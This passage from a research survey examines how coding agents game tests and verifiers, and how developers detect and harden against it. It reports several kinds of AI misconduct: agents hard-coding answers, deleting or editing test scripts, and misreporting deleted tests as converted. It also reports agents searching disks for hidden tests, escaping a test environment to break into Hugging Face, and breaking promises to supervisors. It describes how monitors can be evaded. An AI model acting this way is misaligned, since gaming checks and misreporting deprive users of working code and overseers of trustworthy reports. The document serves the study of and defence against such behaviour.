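| | GPT-5 (in Codex) | Sonnet 4 (in Claude Code) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (in Gemini CLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
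| Shortcut | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test script after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The other nine problems had faulty tests. One of them can be solved with any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For one input, infinitely many pairs are correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. On these nine problems, GPT-5 hard-coded answers four times, Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difference from the other 145 is large.

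Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to catch the fakes. Held-out tests, the standard remedy for overfitting, added little, for reasons that apply well beyond this experiment:

- They raised false alarms. Of the 14 programs that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, four were honest. Three of these were too slow for a large input, and one missed a rare case.
- They missed shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's shortcut programs passed every test, visible and held-out. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same suite, so they had the same gaps. One Claude Code program solved a problem only for sizes up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. If the answer to nearly every large test is 0, extra tests from the same source won't expose such a program.
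- They could show no difference when a fake also failed the visible tests. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few answers and still didn't pass.

The held-out tests caught every hard-coded solution to the 145 sound problems, the most obvious kind of fake. They missed programs with errors that no test in the suite checked for. The same correlation problem limited large test suites in program repair.

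A check for edited files found that Gemini had changed one script and deleted five others. The change removed the script's time limit, but the program Gemini submitted was correct anyway. The deletions came after the tests had passed and looked like tidying up.

The third method was a language model that read the problem and the finished program. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and caught every hack that people had confirmed. The sample was small, with 12 confirmed hacks among 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only programs that some detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would not appear in the count.

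Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, acting as judges, caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case that the judge missed, Opus 4.1 was asked to stop Django from using an outdated option name. It wrote correct code, saw the altered test fail, and then changed the code to give the outdated name priority. It described this as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

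### Parts that pass alone and fail together

SpecBench, the benchmark of 30 large tasks that produced the lookup-table compiler, puts the whole burden on held-out tests. But Zhao and colleagues did not sample them from the visible suite, which tests features singly, and made them combine features instead. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

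The tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. In roughly 2,000 runs in 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Nearly all combinations of agent and model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so the gap between visible and held-out scores depended almost entirely on the held-out tests.

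The gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level exceeded by only a tenth of runs, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size still leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21). Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero.

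More search didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues ran each agent inside one of three search procedures, which choose the version of the code to develop further. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three. The worst gaps often widened as a search went on, because extra steps give the agent more chances to find code that merely scores well, as well as more chances to fix the design.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found that search had a stronger effect. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors. The agents saw the speed of each routine on its own, while a hidden test measured the speed of a full training run that used it. The gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26 percentage points at step 10 to 58 at step 100.

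### Does the gap measure hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking. They argue that the specification already requires features to work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements, and an agent that stops when the visible tests pass has prioritized passing them over completing the task. The alternative explanation is that the agent tried to build the whole system and failed at the hardest part.

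A small calculation shows how far plain failure can go. Suppose an honest programmer gets every single feature right, and each pair of features works together with probability *r*, independently of the other pairs. A test that combines *k* features involves *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so it passes with probability

$$r^{\,k(k-1)/2}.$$

With *r* at 0.9 and five features per test, the program passes all the single-feature tests and 35% of the combined ones. Coincidentally, 35% is also the held-out score of the SpecBench database whose parts could not share information. A better programmer, with *r* at 0.98, would write a program that passes 82% of the combined tests. If *r* stays at 0.9 but each combined test uses only three features, the program passes 73% of them.

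We would therefore expect programmers who never think about the tests to produce a gap that shrinks with skill and grows with complexity, so we can't use either of SpecBench's main trends to distinguish gaming from incomplete work. A gap of zero isn't reassuring either, because programs that fail every test, as some of the compilers in SpecBench did, also have one.

Zhao and colleagues provide a useful comparison themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines under human supervision, for a different project and without SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nobody had optimised it for the visible tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as a function called with too many arguments. The suite its developers had used, GCC's "torture" tests,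 checks only that valid programs work. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a blind spot in the tests seems a better description. (About half of the held-out tests came from that same torture suite, which probably raised the compiler's score.)

The lookup-table "compiler" is different because the visible score rose and the held-out score fell to zero when it replaced the real one. The code confirms that this was a deliberate exploit, since a table of stored outputs isn't an attempt at a compiler. Zhao and colleagues read samples of the programs and found that such exploits were rare, while features that didn't work together were common.

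The database task is a middle case. Most of the gap disappeared once the visible suite included combined tests. This suggests the agents could have connected the features all along but had stopped too early, though the new tests may also have cleared up something they had misunderstood.

In this report's terms, SpecBench mostly measures test overfitting and incompleteness, with a few clear cases of reward hacking. All three problems leave a user who sees only the visible tests with a broken program. The distinction matters for the remedy because a more capable model should produce fewer incomplete programs but may be just as able to write a lookup table of test answers.

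### Overstated success in real sessions

All these experiments put agents in artificial situations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions examined at Transluce, an AI research organisation. Some sessions came from Transluce's staff and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of logs that developers had agreed to contribute.

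Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had claimed more success than the session supported, and GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each verdict that Opus marked severe. A severe case was either flagrant, such as an invented test result, or consequential, such as untested code going live. Severe overstatement occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The study can't rank the models because they did different work.

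In one session, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests to a new format. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary to the user it listed the tests as converted, with a tick.

Zhang's study gives no separate rate for removed tests because it counted them with other ways of avoiding review, such as merging code without approval. Agents that skipped tests often said the failures were old or concerned unrelated files, but seldom checked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* adds that the judge often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered, because it did not have the full codebase.

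The rates of 1.8% and 0.1% are too far apart to assume that either is typical. SWE-chat's contributors are early adopters, and Transluce's staff study agent misbehaviour as their job. The rates are also lower bounds in one respect, because the judge marked a case as severe only if the session itself contained strong evidence.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where each can see what the others have submitted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this affects cheating. The tasks were ImpossibleBench contest problems whose tests included one wrong expected value. Agents were told not to write special cases for test inputs, and to write ABORT if they could not complete the task.

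Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave agents a file with their teammates' code, in which a program that passed the visible tests carried the label "accepted". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three models:

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
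|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, far more than the 7% when it worked alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

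Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not extend to other Claude models or other cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's hack and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

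Agents might copy an accepted cheat because the label acts as permission, or because the code shows them a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed the label and kept the code the same. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, Luna's copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. So permission matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, a reviewing model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it.

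Warnings from an honest teammate helped more when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

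Even when each agent rarely cheats, a team is much more likely to include one that does. If 16 copies of GPT-4.1 each cheat independently 9% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 78%. Once the file lists that cheat as accepted, most of the other copies are likely to use it too, even though no model's weights change. The file works somewhat like GenProg's population of patches, because it keeps what passed for the next attempt to build on.

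Every task in these experiments had a faulty test that no program could pass without cheating, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. No one has yet measured how often cheating starts and spreads on ordinary work.

### How the older expectations fare

Program-repair researchers were already distinguishing patches that pass the tests from correct patches by 2015. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), software-engineering researchers who submit results to SWE-bench typically still make this distinction, while papers written for AI researchers report only how many patches pass. The results for agents support much of the older work. An author can pass visible tests without solving the task, and held-out tests miss errors in behavior that neither set of tests checks. Longer searches can find more programs that score well without being correct, as Prophet's did, although SpecBench's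 results on this are mixed.

The evidence is mixed on the expectation that fakes cluster on tasks the author can't do. EvilGenie supports it, finding little hard-coding on sound problems and a lot on problems with faulty tests. But in ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating requires some understanding of the code. The altered versions can't be solved honestly, so skill can only help a model cheat on them. Skill also seems to explain why the more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench but had smaller gaps in SpecBench, where they could use their skill to do the work. Among the Claude models in ImpossibleBench, though, the newer ones cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, so willingness to cheat varies separately from skill.

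The competent programmer hypothesis, that wrong programs are nearly right, is the least useful guide to choosing tests. The lookup table is not close to being a compiler. GPT-5 added a few lines to a correct solution to create an error code that equals every string. The resulting program was close to right in the ordinary sense, but no standard mutation tool would have produced it.

Tools like GenProg didn't take instructions, so program repair researchers had no reason to study how instructions affect the author of a patch. GenProg's rate of wrong patches depended on its edits, its search and the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% on the same problems and tests when the prompt changed, and GPT-4.1's rose from 9% to 86% after it saw one accepted cheat. A false acceptance rate measured for one agent therefore applies only to the instructions it received and the work it could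 see. Better instructions take little effort and are worth using, but they don't make the verifier harder to fool.

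## Models trained on test results

The agents in those experiments could copy a cheat from a teammate, but unlike training, this did not change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a coding task many times, a verifier such as a test suite scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the procedure uses only the scores, it reinforces an incorrect program that the verifier accepts just as it reinforces a correct one.

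When GenProg found a wrong patch that passed the tests, the patch harmed only the program being repaired, and the next search started from scratch. Training on test results changes a model's weights, and the new weights are used in every later task, including tasks with sound tests and tasks with no tests.

### How a cheat spreads through training

Consider a simplified form of training, in which the trainer keeps only the attempts that pass and teaches the model to produce the same mix of attempts. Let *p* be the share of attempts that cheat. A cheat passes with probability *c* and an honest attempt with probability *r*. After one round, the new share *p*′ satisfies

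$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{c}{r}.$$

Each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by *c*/*r*, where *c* is the pass rate of cheats and *r* is the pass rate of honest attempts. Suppose the model cheats in 1% of attempts, cheats pass 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The odds then triple every round, and after five rounds the model cheats in 71% of attempts. If honest attempts pass 95% of the time instead, cheating slowly disappears.

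On a task the model can't do honestly, *r* is zero, and only attempts that cheat earn a reward. We should therefore expect models to learn cheating mainly on hard or broken tasks, even if they later use it on others. Real training methods take smaller steps than this, and *r* rises as the model gets better at honest work.

To improve the ratio, a trainer can lower *c* by blocking or penalising cheats, or raise *r* by removing tasks whose tests reject correct work. The Qwen team tried both.

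### Which shortcuts paid

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the team trained versions of its model Qwen-Turbo on tasks from real software projects. The team had already closed some obvious leaks by deleting later changes from each project's history, since these could contain the fix, and by cutting off the network where a task didn't need it. An automated review then checked each attempt for suspicious behaviour.

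| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 60.0% |
| Retrieved a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Wrote the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Overfitted the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampered with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
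| Tampered with the code that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team concludes that closing the leaks reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts, but that actively searching for the solution still helped. The first conclusion is less certain than the second because the table mixes easy tasks with hard ones, while training depends on how cheating and honest attempts compare on the same task. An agent may tamper with the tests mostly when it is stuck, in which case tampering would be associated with a low pass rate and still improve the agent's chances on that task.

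### Filtering tasks and watching the agent

The Qwen team built an agent to find bad tasks. It explores the project, reads the tests and judges whether the task description is clear and whether the tests match it. Some descriptions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required a typo in the output. Judging whether the tests matched the description was harder for the agent than judging whether the description was clear.

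Bad tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it usually solved. This matters for cheating as well as wasted effort, because *r* is near zero on a task that no honest attempt can pass. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

The second remedy was a monitor that checks everything an agent did during an attempt: its commands, network connections, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares these with a list of risky patterns, such as searching for the original fix on GitHub. When an attempt matches a pattern, the training procedure subtracts a penalty. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews a sample of recent attempts for new shortcuts, which the team adds to the list.

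The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction credits the filter and the monitor together, but this comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The monitored model looks worse if judged only by its overall pass rate. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while the share of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

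One weakness of this result is that the same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards, so the model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. Suppose 20% of attempts cheat, and the monitor catches 19 in every 20 of these cheats but never catches the remaining kind. If pass rates are the same as before and caught cheats earn no reward, cheating falls to 3.6% of attempts after one round of training. After five rounds it rises to 75%, and the monitor detects none of it.

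Regularly searching for new patterns defends against this, provided that the reviewing agent can recognise a new cheat. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but a count by people who did not help build the monitor would be better evidence.

The team met a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. When judges scored the source code and screenshots, length could inflate the scores, and the models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, gave better results without the growth in length.

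### Must every fixed reward fail?

The Qwen team draws a general conclusion from its experiments: "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". (The *policy* is the model in training.) The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can't say completely what they want from a program until a counterexample shows them what they left out, so every verifier measures a stand-in for it.
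2. A stronger model finds more of the places where the stand-in and the intention differ, and training rewards it for using them.
3. A fixed verifier keeps the same gaps while the model gets better at finding them.
4. The verifier must therefore keep changing along with the model.

The paper cites Rice's theorem as independent support, but that theorem doesn't rule out a verifier that never accepts a wrong program.

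The first step fails when the specification is exact. Suppose a trainer rewards a model for multiplying matrices and scores each answer with Freivalds' check, using 40 new random vectors each time, on a machine the model can't access. The chance that a wrong product passes has the same upper bound for a weak model and a very strong one. A lucky pass wouldn't teach the model a usable trick, because no method of writing wrong products can pass more often than the bound allows.

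A reward also stops being effective once a model passes nearly every time, because the scores no longer separate good attempts from bad ones. The team calls this saturation. Harder problems fix this, and the verifier can stay the same. The same proof checker can score easy and hard theorems, although Lean's kernel bugs show that even a checker whose task stays the same may need repairs.

The argument holds for test suites, for models acting as judges, and for most ordinary software, where nobody has an exact specification. All four of the team's own kinds of reward belong in that group. The argument fails when a model can't use skill to get a wrong answer accepted, which is true of some tasks.

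### Do learned exploits carry over?

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, examines whether training teaches models something wider than a single exploit, such as deleting one particular file, which could be stopped by closing that hole. The group collected about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. One of these verifiers computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted program, so the program can replace the inputs with cases whose answers are already known. A secure verifier also checks each program, and a program that passes only the flawed one is a suspected hack.

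The researchers fine-tuned open models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. The table gives approximate success rates on these new exploits.

| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Under 5% |

Both models could find kinds of exploits they hadn't trained on, but only GPT-OSS did so regularly without being asked. Two models with the same skill at finding exploits can therefore differ greatly in how often they use it unprompted.

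Models learned to hack much more slowly through reinforcement learning. Smaller Qwen models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, hardly learned to hack at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier had missed. One possible reason for the slow learning, based on the formula above, is that multiplying the odds of a cheat has little effect when the model almost never tries one. A more capable model will find exploits by chance more often, so these results are only weak evidence that larger models would learn to hack as slowly.

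*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on new problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find it anyway. The models searched the project's git history for the fix, then git's internal storage, and then the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mainly on the hardest problems.

Gui thinks models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. The habit is concentrated on hard problems, which fits this explanation because training rewards a successful search most on those tasks. Looking through the history is weak evidence by itself, since human programmers also do it when they investigate a bug. Searching the disk for hidden tests is harder to explain innocently. The most direct way to determine the cause would be to train two copies of one model, one with leaks and one without,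 and compare them.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Working for the grader

A model might learn an even more general strategy, which is to work out what the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards and do that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model whose goal is to do the job, as long as the grader rewards doing the job.

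*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes. One copy of the model is fine-tuned on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers describing a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy is fine-tuned on documents describing the reverse. Both copies then write code. If the first writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

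The documents need to describe the preferences of both the grader and the user. In early trials that described only one party's preferences, the models acted as if other people shared them, so a model could follow the grader's preferences in order to please the user. Putting the preferences in the prompt instead wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the checkpoints' preferences changed little.

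They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and can finish the job only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
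|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before reading any documents. It already acted as if finishing the job mattered most, and it acted honestly once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

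*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives a cruder example. A user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. The account also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip every difficult test is reward hacking, but it isn't necessarily thinking about a grader. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

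Training a model to cheat on tests seems to make it more responsive to the grader, even in a harmless matter such as how to write a list. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models to do this. With that training, the measured preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They attributed this to the model having favoured the grader before that training. They also considered whether the increase in the o3 results occurred because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, but found that neither this nor several other explanations could account for it. The percentages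 come from unfinished versions of an old model, and a released model with safety training may behave quite differently.

Anthropic has found worse side effects. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that as a model learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own production training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging work on AI safety. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this other misbehaviour, but the model kept cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task, and note that the remedy can still have unwanted effects. According to InternetUA, Anthropic's August 2026 research on reward-seeking also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds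 of misbehaviour.

Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned.

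### Low cheating rates in late 2026

However, some of the newest models appear to cheat rarely. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and its test scenarios are private. The table combines its figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

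| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences between them are evidence that a developer's choices matter a great deal and that reinforcement learning doesn't have to lead to frequent cheating.

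The low figures are less informative about how a model behaves elsewhere. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Repeating a scenario doesn't show how a model behaves in other scenarios. Even if the 25 were a random sample of all situations and a model cheated in none of them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of situations (with 95% confidence). The test also counts behavior other than gaming verifiers. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was using.

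Other tests give very different rates of cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Thirteen models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%, with only Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 computer-security tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. All but one of the models cheated.

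Kouremetis also tried to stop the cheating with a strict prompt, which included a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheats would fail automatically. The prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. Models that continued to cheat shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test. Earlier audits of Cybench, a collection of security tasks, had found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. The audits covered different models and counted different things, but the wide gap suggests that an auditor's care has a large effect on the rate they find.

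### Better values or better recognition

A low rate may also mean that the model detected the test. Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limits on the test bench because their software was programmed to detect it, but a model can detect a test without anyone programming it to.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tried this with an environment built to tempt models into cheating. The author ran it with and without one extra line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

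| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% cheated | 53% cheated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% cheated | 7% cheated |

Without the line, the newer model cheated less than the older one, which looks like an improvement in values. But Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test in some of those runs without being told. Let *a* be the share of runs in which it did, and *u* its cheating rate in the rest. If it cheats 7% of the time whenever it recognises a test, then

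$$34\% = 7\%\cdot a + u\,(1-a).$$

If the model never recognised the test, *u* is 34% and all of the improvement is real. If it recognised the test in 46% of runs, *u* is 57%, the same as for Fable 5.1, and recognition explains all of the improvement. The experiment can't show where *u* lies between 34% and 57%.

Anthropic has published some figures on how often its models recognize tests, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model of the same generation, a judge found that the model's internal state treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Three other recent Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. The scenarios differed from peralice's, so the closeness of 43% to 46% is probably a coincidence. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little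 about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The 7% could also have arisen without any plan to deceive, if the agent took a line about measuring behaviour as an instruction to avoid shortcuts, much as GPT-5 responded to the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench. This should not reassure users much, because they don't normally tell an agent that it is in a benchmark.

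peralice's other results count against a large change in values. On a wider set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, about 30%. (Gray Swan has the two level at 4.1%.) In some of the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, Fable's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected a fault in the graders. The code turned out to contain different numbers from the ones Fable had reported.

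The author then tried an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had an unintentional flaw. Fable 5.2 exploited it by moving work outside the timed part of the program and by tuning the code to the test data. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

Both explanations probably apply to Fable 5.2, with recognition accounting for much of the improvement on obvious traps. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret because none of these studies ran the same comparison on that model.

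Training against cheating can produce a model that never cheats or one that cheats only where it sees no trap. Suppose a developer builds some environments as traps and penalises every cheat in them. Both models avoid the penalty. If the rest of the training contains flaws that nobody has noticed, the second model also collects rewards by exploiting them, so training will tend to favour it. Adding more traps of the same recognisable kind doesn't help. Traps that look like ordinary work should help, and so should repairing the ordinary tasks, because a model gains nothing from telling traps from ordinary tasks if cheating earns no reward in either.

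A developer could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to measure the two explanations separately. They suggest using it for other traits that a model's awareness of testing would obscure. The developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents implying that a certain kind of task is always a test, and another on documents implying that such tasks always come from real users. If both copies cheat equally rarely, the low rate doesn't depend on the model recognising the test.

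## Attacking and repairing verifiers: the Terminal Bench experiment

A cheat works only if a verifier accepts it, whatever habits the model picked up in training. Developers can therefore attack their own verifiers before a model does, and repair the weaknesses they find. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used language models for both the attacks and the repairs.

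### An audit of 1,860 tasks

The experiment first measured how many existing tasks a model could cheat on. The tasks came from five collections, including the widely used Terminal Bench, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, for example to set up a server or recover files. A script called the verifier then checks the result. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received each task with instructions to pass without doing the work, but couldn't read the verifier.

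The three models passed 4,848 times. A model acting as judge classed 3,632 of these passes (75%) as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks occurred in 409 environments (22%), where an environment is a task together with its machine and verifier. People checked the first 49 of these environments and found no false alarms. If those 49 are typical, fewer than about 6% of the 409 were flagged by mistake.

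The total number of hackable environments depends on how one counts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) described an earlier stage of the project, with the same 3,632 hacks but only 323 hackable environments out of 1,968. For Terminal Bench 2.0, the number of hackable tasks rose from 13 of 89 in that paper to 47 in the later one. A change in how the researchers merged tasks that appear in several collections may explain the difference. Even the higher figure is probably too low, since another attacker might hack tasks that these three models didn't.

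Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task asked for a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. In different runs, agents faked the installed software, the running display program and the tool that reports the sizes. Blocking any one of these fakes would have left the other two possible.

### Separation, attack and repair

The repair method has five steps:

1. Separate the grading. The system runs a known correct solution on a throwaway machine and notes which files it changes. From then on, it grades agents' work in a fresh sandbox, which holds the verifier and a clean copy of the original machine. Only files on the resulting list cross over from the agent's machine.
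2. Attack. A model reads the verifier's source code and the list of files, and gets three attempts to pass without doing the task.
3. Repair. If an attack succeeds, a model changes the verifier, the list or the agent's machine to block it.
4. Protect honest work. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the checks, every stored honest solution must still pass, and a fresh agent that hasn't seen the verifier must solve the task.
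5. Repeat, for up to 15 rounds. The loop can stop early when all three attacks in a round fail.

GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired the Terminal Bench verifiers. Zeng and colleagues then tested the results with three stronger models to learn whether current models can prepare verifiers for future ones. They used 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates before repair are higher than for Terminal Bench as a whole.

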